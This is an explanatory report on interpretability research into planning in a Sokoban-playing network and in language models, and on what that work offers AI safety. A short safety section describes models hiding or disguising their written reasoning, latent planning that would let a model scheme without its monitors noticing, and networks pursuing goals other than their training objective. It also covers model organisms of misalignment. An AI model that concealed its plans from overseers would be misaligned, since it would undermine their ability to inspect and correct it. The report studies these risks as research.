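# What interpreting small planning agents can teach about the safety of frontier AI

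## The question and the terms it needs

Neural networks acquire their abilities in training, and their developers seldom know how the finished networks work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. Some study small networks that appear to plan, such as one with 1.29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Others study large language models of the sort that companies deploy. Both groups often give the safety of the most capable AI systems as a reason for their work, but how much the small networks can contribute to that goal is an open question.

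In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push against a wall can make the level unsolvable, and the game rewards thinking ahead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a 1.29-million-parameter recurrent network to play the game and released it for others to examine. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined by hand all 96 channels of its hidden state, each of which is a grid of internal activity laid over the board. They could interpret 75 of the channels and saw no pattern in the other 21. They call this a partial reverse-engineering, but by their account the explanation applies to every board, not only those they tried, because it rests on the network's weights.

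The same effort explains much less of a language model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They needed a circuit of 20,000 to 30,000 elements to explain its choice of a single next token (a word or piece of a word), and they counted a circuit as sufficient if it recovered 60% of the model's original output. Explaining the next token requires a new circuit. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. The team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on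 making advanced AI go well. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) urged other researchers to ground their work in measurable tasks tied to safety goals.

The language model matters more, so understanding even a fragment of it may be worth more than a nearly complete account of a puzzle-playing agent. But researchers may learn something from the puzzle-playing agent that nobody could have learned from the larger system. To judge between these possibilities, we need to know what researchers mean by "planning" when they claim to have found it, and what their tools can establish.

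### Plans, plan representations and search

In 2019, well before anyone had looked inside this type of Sokoban network, its designers noticed that it solved more levels if they gave it extra time before the first move. They claimed on that basis that the network plans, but did not say precisely what they meant. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues later supplied definitions.

A *plan*, in their usage, is a sequence of future actions. That is a weak notion, since anything that acts will turn out to have performed some sequence or other. The notion that does the work is a *causally represented plan*, or plan representation. Write z_t for the network's internal activity now, s_k for a hypothetical future state of the board, and a_k for the action the network would take there. The network represents its plan if a simple model m meets two conditions:

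- Prediction: m(z_t, s_k) comes close to a_k, on average, for future steps k. In plain words, an observer can look at the activity now and ask "if a box comes to this square later, which way will it go?", and usually get the right answer.
- Causality: if the observer alters z_t, the later actions change in the way m predicts.

*Search* means generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. A network can hold a plan without searching for it.

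A network that has memorised a reflex, such as pushing whenever a box stands between the player and an adjacent target, will often make the right move. It is not planning, because nothing inside it represents the move after that. Being able to predict a network's future outputs does not show that it plans either. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that prints the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, ... An observer could probably read many of its future outputs from its internal activity, but the task requires no planning because each number follows from the one before.

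Suppose a network's activity before the first move represents a route for one box, down two squares and then right two. The network follows this route, and if a researcher edits the activity on one square, the box leaves the route there. The network has a plan representation, but it is not searching, because no alternative route ever appears in its activity.

To test whether the network compares several plans, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes to the target, down-then-right and right-then-down. Both routes became active inside the Sokoban network, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is search in the full sense only if the strength of a route's activity counts as an evaluation of its outcome. In their 2024 paper,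 Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

Definitions of "planning" vary. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide its actions. This report uses "planning" more broadly, to mean that a network forms a representation of a plan and acts on it, without requiring evaluation. It uses "search" to mean comparing alternatives. The distinction matters for safety because a system that ranks plans must have some standard to rank them by, and that standard is the closest thing it has to a goal.

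### Reading a network and changing it

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding of a network by whether one can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical aim, such as controlling it better.

A *linear probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether their Sokoban agent represents where boxes will go. For each square they defined five answers: the next box on this square will leave it upwards, downwards, to the left, to the right, or never. They then ran the agent on thousands of levels, recorded what happened, and trained the probe to predict the answer from the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent holds for that square. The probe multiplies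 those numbers by a set of weights for each answer, adds them up, and picks the answer with the highest total. They deliberately kept the probe small, with only 160 parameters, because a powerful one might work out the route itself. They also trained similar probes on the raw board, and these did far worse.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used one probe to read the player's own future movements from an agent's activity, and another to read the movements of boxes. The player probe scored 72 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, but when they edited the activity to change what the probe read, the agent's action changed to match in only about 7% of cases. The box probe scored 86, and editing what it read changed the action to match in 49% of cases, so the information about boxes had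 much more influence on what the agent did.

That editing is a *causal intervention*, in which researchers change internal activity and observe whether behaviour changes as they predicted. In one form, activation patching, they copy activity from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues describe a language model that completes "the capital of France is". If activity copied from a run on "the capital of Italy is" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the place that received the copy carries information about which country is in question. Ablation sets some activity to zero or otherwise deletes it. Steering pushes activity along a chosen direction, for instance towards "this box goes left".

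Interventions also have a weakness. Heavy steering puts a network in a state that training didn't prepare it for, and it may malfunction. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that strong settings could make the agent act at random. Nainani and colleagues classify such cases as "can't say", because if steering turns the output into nonsense, one cannot tell whether it removed a plan or just broke the model. So an intervention provides little evidence unless it causes a specific change that was predicted.

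### Two senses of "model organism"

Biologists learn about many species by intensively studying a few "model organisms", such as fruit flies, mice and *E. coli*. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term for networks they study in a similar way. Sharkey and colleagues want such a network to be open, cheap to use, trained by a repeatable process, available in several copies from different random starting points, and representative of a broad range of systems. The Sokoban network easily meets most of these conditions, but whether it is representative is disputed. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that relying on small toy models may encourage methods that fail in settings that matter more for safety.

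The other sense comes from alignment research. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), researchers at Anthropic proposed deliberately producing dangerous failures in the lab to study what causes them and which remedies work. A speaker in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compared this to mouse studies, in which researchers create an example of the disease in the lab. The proposal ranks these demonstrations by realism. In the least realistic, a model behaves badly because its makers explicitly trained or prompted it to. In more realistic ones, the bad behaviour appears under conditions that favour it, then under ordinary training. In the most realistic, it appears despite training designed to prevent it.

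Planting a behaviour in a model organism can damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined two language models that each showed their implanted behaviour about 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, one answered normally and the other began repeating itself. Across 19 such models, a common tool that translates internal activity into words tended to expose the implanted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The way a test model was trained can therefore make an interpretability tool look good or bad.

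Small planners are mostly model organisms of the fruit-fly kind. The planner in the Sokoban network, for example, arose from training on the game without anyone deliberately putting it there. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues nevertheless present the network as a model organism of *mesa-optimization*, where a trained model itself pursues an objective by internal optimization, possibly a different objective from the one its training rewarded. Alignment researchers worry about this phenomenon, and the network shows it in a harmless form, so it has features of both kinds of model organism.

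### Why planning bears on safety

Approving an agent's goal does not mean approving every way of reaching it. An agent told to cut a company's storage costs might delete the backups. If it reacts one step at a time, people have at least a chance of noticing the drift. An agent that plans can have chosen the whole sequence before its first visible step, and each step may look innocent on its own. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues note more generally that agents which take complicated sequences of actions may reach their goals in ways that people find hard to anticipate.

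One remedy is for overseers to read the model's plan, since language models often write out their reasoning before they act. But a model may not write its plan down, or may act on a different plan from the one it writes. Later models may learn to omit things from this visible reasoning or to disguise it, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS that draws here on research by Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanna and Ameisen worry about latent planning, which happens in a model's internal activity and does not show in its text, because it could let a model scheme without alerting those who monitor it. If researchers could find plan representations in such a model, overseers could inspect those as well as the model's written reasoning.

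A plan serves a goal, and a network may internalise a goal that differs from the one its developers trained it on and still do well in training. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues hope that learning how networks represent plans and objectives will eventually help to detect and correct such cases. They studied the Sokoban network as a first step.

### Four things a small planner could teach

Researchers who say that small planners are instructive may mean quite different things, and the literature has no settled way to classify these meanings. This report divides them into mechanisms, regularities, methods and existence proofs.

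A **mechanism** is a particular computation in a particular network. In the Sokoban network, for example, certain weights extend a route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Knowing this helps with a large system only if that system performs much the same computation, which requires a closely similar architecture and task.

**A regularity** is a pattern that holds across many networks. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks that shared the original's design and game but were trained from different random starting points. The earlier Sokoban work also reported a causally represented plan in a ResNet, which has a different design. A regularity extends to a large system only if that system shares whatever produces the pattern, which may or may not include size, architecture or task.

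A **method** is a way of investigating, such as the three-step procedure Bush and colleagues set out: probe for concepts that would be useful in planning, look for signs that the agent forms and revises plans out of them, and intervene to confirm that the plans affect what it does. This method can apply to a large system that differs in almost every other respect, as long as researchers can read and alter the system's internal activity and can say what a plan would consist of. The second requirement is easy to meet in Sokoban, where researchers can play the level to the end and record which way each box went.

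An **existence proof** shows that something can occur. Bush and colleagues claim the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents, which learn from reward and have no explicit model of their environment to plan with, can learn to plan. A single case is enough to establish a claim of this kind, whether or not large systems resemble the small one. Resemblance does matter when judging how likely a large system is to learn to plan.

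One experiment can yield all four. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues described a mechanism when they watched one route suppress another, and they had a modest regularity once they found the same suppression in four more networks. Cutting the connections to see whether both routes would survive is a method others could try elsewhere. The whole result proves that a network trained only on reward can hold two routes at once and settle on one.

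## What small planners have taught so far

Most of what researchers know about planning inside small networks comes from Sokoban, and nearly all of that from one family of networks. A standard level is a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge, which leaves 8 by 8 squares for play. The player must push four boxes onto four targets by moving up, down, left or right. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their network with rewards of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and penalties of 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

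### A network that solves more levels when it waits

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. At the time, game-playing programs that planned usually relied on a model of the game and a search procedure that their makers had supplied, or on a network built to mimic such a procedure. Guez and his co-authors at DeepMind wanted to know whether a fairly ordinary network could learn to plan from reward alone.

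The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. In the main version, each of three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, and the update for a square depends mainly on that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move. Each run is called a "tick", and the memory carries over between ticks and between moves. Information spreads from neighbour to neighbour, except through a shortcut that passes a summary of the whole board to every square.

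After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels. The next best design, a ResNet (a standard image network with no memory between moves), solved 96%. Several networks with built-in planning-like structure solved 56% to 84%. When the DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance dropped by only 3.5%.

Guez and colleagues then gave the trained networks extra thinking time by overriding their moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the networks kept computing while the board stayed the same. DRC networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network showed no such gain. Two later papers put the gain at 4.7%, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues attribute it to six thinking steps, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues to feeding in the first observation ten times. Six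 is probably right, because the earlier paper, which gives that number, also plots success against thinking time, with a slight drop beyond 16 steps.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by a network's behaviour, not by what happens inside it. They treated generalising well, learning from little data and performing better with more thinking time as signs of planning. But Bush and colleagues point out that a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Ruling that out required looking at the network's internal activity.

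### Reading the plan and editing it

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and used the probes described earlier, which predict where the next box on each square will go. A probe that received only the network's activity for one square did almost as well as one that also received the activity for the eight squares around it. So the network keeps its information about a square in its activity for that square.

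They also tested a rival idea, that the network stores a list of coming moves, such as "left, left, up, right". If it did, a probe should be able to read each of the player's next ten actions. They trained such probes on the network's activity across the whole board. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square ones, but did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. The plan is therefore less like a list of moves than a map with arrows that show which way a box will leave a square, but not when.

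The map covers moves many steps ahead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could read more than 90% of box moves from the network's activity 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than the median solution to an ordinary training level (30 steps).

To test whether the network uses this map, both groups edited it. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short way and a long way to the same result, where the unedited agent takes the short way. They changed the activity so that the probe would read "never" along the short way and the appropriate first direction on the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. Edits to the player's path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 81% of cases in the third layer and 56% in the first. Random edits of similar size worked surprisingly often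 for the player, sending it the long way about 30% of the time. For boxes, random edits succeeded in 31.5% of cases in the first layer but only 4% in the third, so the third layer provides much stronger evidence.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test. They took about 24,000 cases from difficult standard levels and tried to change the direction of a move by editing a single square. Edits to box directions worked 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would obviously have stranded the box, which the agent tended not to make. The researchers therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, and success rose to 82.5%. This measure is more lenient because it tests whether they could redirect a box at all, not whether a given edit works. They suspect that some failures arose because they had edited one square and left the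 rest of the map contradicting it.

Their edits to the player's path worked only about 7% of the time, compared with 99% for Bush and colleagues. The levels probably explain much of the gap. In the handmade ones, the player has to walk a long way to reach the boxes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found that the activity for the player's movement affects its moves only when it is not pushing a box. On difficult levels, the player is often pushing one. Anyone comparing success rates between papers has to check what the researchers edited and on which levels, because the measured effect of the same representation can vary from almost none to decisive.

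### What the network does with extra time

The map is poor at the start of a level and improves tick by tick. Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps and found that the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra ticks. To see how extra thinking time changes play, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues picked out levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. In the failures, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. With time to think, it avoided that mistake. So at least part of the gain that Guez and colleagues measured seems to come from the agent waiting to take the first easy reward until the rest of the plan is ready.

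The agent can also gain time to compute without help. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Every step reduces its reward, so one would expect training to remove the habit. They proposed that this "pacing" gives the network time to compute, and collected 13,702 cycles to test the idea. Most began in the first five steps of a level. The map was worse at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere (a probe score of 51 against 68 out of 100), and it improved faster during the cycle.

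The experiments are more convincing than those correlations. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of levels. They also trained new networks that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more those networks waited, while the total time they spent pacing or waiting stayed about the same. A few cycles are probably accidents, but most seem to give the network more time to compute. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle did badly, so the network may not represent that it is pacing.

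The two groups disagreed about what the network computes in this time. Bush and colleagues saw arrows extend forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, for several boxes at once, and saw the network abandon routes that turned out to be blocked. They concluded that it runs something like a parallel search from both ends and evaluates routes as it goes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also saw plans change, but found no sign of two plans present together or of any mechanism for comparing them. They trained probes to find a value attached to each plan, but found none. The levels that needed more thinking were also not those on which A*, a standard search algorithm, examines more positions. They therefore reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

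### The weights that build the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied the same network and found that they did not need probes, because many of its 96 channels directly represent which way a box or the player will move from each square. In a "path channel" for rightward pushes, for instance, high activity on a square means that a box there will go right. They counted 59 path channels: 20 for the movements of boxes, ten for those of the player, and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark the positions of targets, boxes or the player, eight carry the next move to the output, and 21 have no label.

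An arrow doesn't show when a box will move, so the network could confuse the plans for two boxes that need to cross the same square in different directions. It handles this by using separate channels for moves in the near future (up to about ten steps) and for later moves. Until the first box has crossed, its arrow in the near-future channels blocks the second box's arrow, which then moves from the later channels into the near-future ones.

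Since the plan sits in identifiable channels, the researchers could read from the weights between those channels how the network constructs it. A simplified update rule shows the main parts. Let R(x) be the activity for "a box on square x goes right", and D(x) the activity for "a box on square x goes down". At each tick, roughly,

new R(x) = v(x) + s·R(x) + f·R(left of x) + b·R(right of x) + t·D(above x) − w·D(x)

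where s, f, b, t and w are positive weights. The real network has several channels for each direction and passes these sums through further steps that limit and gate them, but the terms correspond to mechanisms that the researchers found:

- v(x) is the contribution of what the network sees. It is positive around boxes and on the approach to targets, where it starts a route, and negative at obstacles.
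- s keeps existing activity going.
- f extends a route forwards. A box pushed right from the square on the left arrives at x, and may continue to the right.
- b extends a route backwards. If the route has a box going right from the next square along, one way to get the box there is to push it right from x.
- t allows a turn. A box pushed down from the square above lands on x and may then go right. The turning weights are smaller than the straight ones, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.
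- w makes directions compete, because a strong "down" on a square suppresses "right" on the same square.

The weights f, b and t contain the part of Sokoban's rules that determines where a box ends up after a push. The network learned this from reward, without being given the rules, as part of a method for extending routes.

The same weights also undo mistakes. When a route to the right runs into a wall at x, v(x) drives R(x) below zero. At the next tick, the term b·R(x) lowers the activity of the previous square on the route. That square then lowers the one before it, and so on, so the route weakens from its end backward.

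Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues followed this process on a 20 by 20 level. Working backwards from the target, the network came to a fork where the route could continue straight or turn. It went straight because the weights for continuing straight are larger, then turned further on and hit a wall. Negative activity spread from the wall back towards the fork, the failed branch weakened, and the other branch grew until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on cases from 512 levels. It prevented backtracking about 85% of the time in the channels for the distant future, but only 49% of the time in those for the near future. They attribute the lower figure to the other functions of negative activity in the near-future channels, such as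 the competition between directions.

### One box with two equally good routes

In the level where the box can go down then right or right then down, the observation alone is enough to start both routes. Early in the first step, the box's square is active for both "down" and "right" at about the same strength, and there is also activity near the target. Over the next few ticks, the straight weights lengthen these segments from both ends, and the turning weights extend them around the corners. A negative contribution at the target stops activity from spreading past it.

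Meanwhile "down" and "right" compete on the box's own square, where a tiny advantage can decide the winner. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that both start at 1. At every tick, "down" is multiplied by 1.1 and "right" by 1.0, and each loses half of the other's previous value. After one tick "down" is at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5. After two they are at 0.41 and 0.20, and after three "right" has fallen just below zero while "down" is still at 0.35. In the real network, "down" stays strong because the rest of the winning route is also supporting it.

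The Sokoban network settled on "down" over "right" before the end of the second step because its weights reinforce "down" slightly more. Nothing on the board favoured "down". Without the competition between directions, both routes survive, so the network can hold two alternatives at once. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had looked for this ability and not found it.

It is harder to say whether the network *evaluates* the alternatives. In this example it breaks a tie. In a more informative experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each missing its last two squares. Although every step reduces the reward, the network chose the longer route, which reached the junction with stronger activity. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one still lacked two, the network chose the shorter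 one.

The network thus favours whichever route connects first and most strongly. This usually gives the right answer, because short routes take fewer ticks to complete, but the network doesn't seem to represent a route's length or cost anywhere in the path channels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare a route's strength to an estimate of its value, though they list ways in which the two differ. They base part of their case that the network is a mesa-optimizer on this comparison.

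This partly explains the earlier disagreement. Bush and colleagues were right that the network works from both ends and discards bad routes. But researchers looking for a separate score attached to each plan would not find one, because each route's strength serves as its score. The Sokoban network is a borderline example of search in the full sense. It rejects routes that fail and prefers routes that connect quickly, but there is little sign that it weighs outcomes beyond that.

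### How much of the network the account explains

To check that they had found the right channels, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues erased the information that selected channels carried over from the previous step. Those channels could still respond to the current board but could not carry a plan forward. Erasing this information from the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because erasing more channels might do more damage regardless of what they contain, the researchers also tested random sets of 37 path channels, which gave a drop of 41.3%. The path channels clearly matter most for planning, though the 10.5% drop from the other channels is too large to ignore.

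The researchers also edited the channels directly and measured how often the agent took an alternative action. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time. The comparable figure for the earlier probes is their best-case 82.5%, since both tests allow any alternative direction, and the difference is within the margins of error. For the player's movements, the success rate rose much more, from 20.7% to 53.2%. The researchers attribute this gain to the probes having given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

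The account also let them repair a failure. The network's final stage accepts only the original board size, so for larger boards they used a replacement that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had built. The network could then solve a simple zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares, but it failed on anything larger no matter how long it had to think. They could see why in the path channels, where activity fades as a route grows longer, so distant ends never meet. The later team scaled the weights that update and maintain the memory by a factor of 1.2. Without retraining, the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the fork, which it had previously failed even at 30 by 30.

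That is a good test of understanding, since the researchers diagnosed the fault from the mechanism before trying to fix it. Two details complicate the result. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix describing the experiment gives 1.2 and shows the plan going round in a loop at 1.4, with chaotic activity elsewhere. Also, strengthening narrower sets of weights, such as those of the path channels alone, did not work as well. That narrower change might have been expected to be enough if the path channels were the whole mechanism.

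Other parts of the network's behaviour remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the account does not cover how it decides to switch. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also found a level on which the network tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

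The channel labels are approximate. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the positions of objects and the future moves of the boxes and the player. The average correlation was 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for channels that combine directions. It was not much lower, at 0.40, for the 21 unlabeled channels, which suggests that some of them may also carry parts of the plan. The researchers regard these correlations as lower bounds, because such simple features cannot capture a plan that is still growing or a route that the network has rejected. That seems fair, but the 75 channels counted as interpretable still include some that researchers understand only loosely.

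### Whether small planners plan alike

The best evidence that the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run comes from four additional DRC networks that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 channels in each that predicted future moves, compared with 38 in the original. All four had similar weights for extending routes forwards and backwards, and the researchers report that most also had the pattern in which each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others. Comparing weights is weaker evidence than repeating every intervention, but similar weights are unlikely to do very different things.

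The structure also forms early. In the original network, the competition between directions was in place after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. Bush and colleagues followed their separately trained DRC over its first 50 million steps and found that it began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

These findings hold only partly in smaller or differently built networks. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues examined a DRC with one layer and one tick per move. It also paces and also improves its plan when it has time, but its plans are reliable only over short distances and it solves fewer levels.

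The Sokoban ResNet differs more. It has 3.07 million parameters and no memory, so it must work out everything afresh at each move. A probe still read future box directions from its activity with a score of 84.5 out of 100, about as well as in the DRC, and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The plan improves through the early and middle layers within a single pass, and waiting does not help. The paper's introduction describes this as a causally represented plan, but the supporting experiments only test what probes can predict and include no intervention like the ones on the DRC. They therefore show only that both designs contain readable information about the future. Further experiments would be needed to show whether the ResNet acts on that information and whether it builds its routes in a similar way. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban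 ResNet, and in a DRC that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an arbitrary agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

Work on other games has mostly answered narrower questions. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a far stronger player of a far harder game. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues consider the result mechanistic evidence that the network looks a few moves ahead, and Bush and colleagues note that the study did not investigate whether it can plan more broadly. Looking a few moves ahead would be equally consistent with a method like the DRC's and with a quite different one.

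In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that finds its way through a maze, a task closer to Sokoban. In their title, they claim some control over the agent's behaviour. But Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues place the study among those that identify what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it has learned. Researchers can redirect an agent by changing what it represents without knowing whether it planned a route.

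In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) recovered an algorithm from a transformer that finds paths through small binary trees. Researchers understand this network more thoroughly than the other two, but it also has the simplest task, and Bush and colleagues regard what it does as a much simpler form of reasoning than planning. A path through a tree has no boxes that can get stuck and no rival plans for the same square, so this network did not need much of the machinery that the DRC developed.

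## What is known about planning inside language models

The Sokoban network can keep a plan only in its internal activity, but a language model can also write one down in its visible reasoning or in notes and use that text later as input.

It isn't obvious that language models plan latently. They produce text one token at a time, and for most of their training they learn only to predict the next token. A model could write fluent sentences by choosing each word to fit the words before it. That works badly for rhyming verse, where a line has to end on a certain sound and still make sense, because a writer who doesn't think of the rhyme until the last word will often find that no rhyming word fits.

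### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, by having it finish rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to represent the model's activity as a long list of *features*. Most features are off at any moment and each tends to respond to one concept, which makes them easier to interpret than raw activity. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

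The researchers then edited those features. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model ended the line on other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", because the original "like a starving" would have made no sense before "habit". The researchers also inserted a feature for "green", which neither rhymes nor suits the scene, and the model wrote a line ending in "green". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in the inserted word 70% of the time. When they tried an edit at each position in one poem, it worked only at the line break.

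This is good evidence of latent planning, because the edits changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. It is less clear how often the model plans like this. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had improvised the rest or the transcoder had missed the plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that the findings rest on a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot examine.

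### Planning forward and planning backward

Hanna and Ameisen turned the rhyming result into a definition. By their account, a language model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of some word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word later on, beyond the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write text in between that makes the word fit.

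The second condition excludes cases that would otherwise look like planning. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called. The representation of "Austin" doesn't affect the word that leads up to it, so the model meets only the first condition.

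To test both conditions, Hanna and Ameisen used sentences in which a small word depends on a later one. One example is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". English uses "a" far more often than "an", so a model that simply followed the odds would write "a". To write "an", it needs some information about the noun first. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the computation runs roughly as follows:

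1. At the word "is", the description of the job activates features for accounting and accountants.
2. Those features activate others that promote "accountant" as an output, including one for words that begin with "acc".
3. These in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. The model writes "an" and then "accountant".

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features for the planned word. Setting those features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences where a model had correctly written it. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying the features by five made it much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The same changes to the planned-word features had almost no effect on sentences that called for "a", which fits the explanation because a model can get those right by choosing the more common article.

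Hanna and Ameisen found that the planning features act on the output partly through intermediate features. When they boosted the planning features while holding all the others fixed, so that the planning features could act only directly on the output, the effect became much weaker. This counts against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, just because the two words so often occur together. They also found that the models plan in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the number determines whether the verb should be "is" or "are". This answers the objection that "an accountant" is in effect one long word, since it is hard to regard "is 1 dog left" that way.

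They compared five sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest chose "an" consistently.

| Size (billions of parameters) | When the sentence needs "an" | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 | The model always writes "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 | It sometimes writes "an", more often at the larger size | Active mostly when the model succeeds |
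| 14 | It writes "an" more than 80% of the time | Active in large numbers, even when it fails |

The middle-sized models thus have part of the mechanism. In the sentences about dogs, models under 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their failures don't come from not knowing the answer.

### Little preparation for the rhyme in Qwen-3

Writing "an" before "accountant" means planning one word ahead. To test for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets and had the Qwen-3 models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting near-rhymes that match only in the vowel.

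The researchers traced how the larger models arrived at their rhymes and found a different process from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models begin the second line with little sign of a plan and mostly work out the rhyme near the end of the line. There, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and cause the models to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. That sound then influences which word they write.

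An intervention supported the same conclusion. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. That is a reasonable rate given how often they rhyme normally, so these models do plan forward. To test backward planning, the researchers took the second lines written under this influence and removed the last word. If the models had been preparing for the new rhyme, these lines should have led to it more often than the original lines did. The steered models produced the new rhyme about equally often after both sets of lines, so the test found no evidence of backward planning.

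The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in the middle of ordinary children's stories, the larger models more often produced a whole phrase that led up to the word. The effect depended on the strength of the boost, and the researchers want more evidence before calling it planning.

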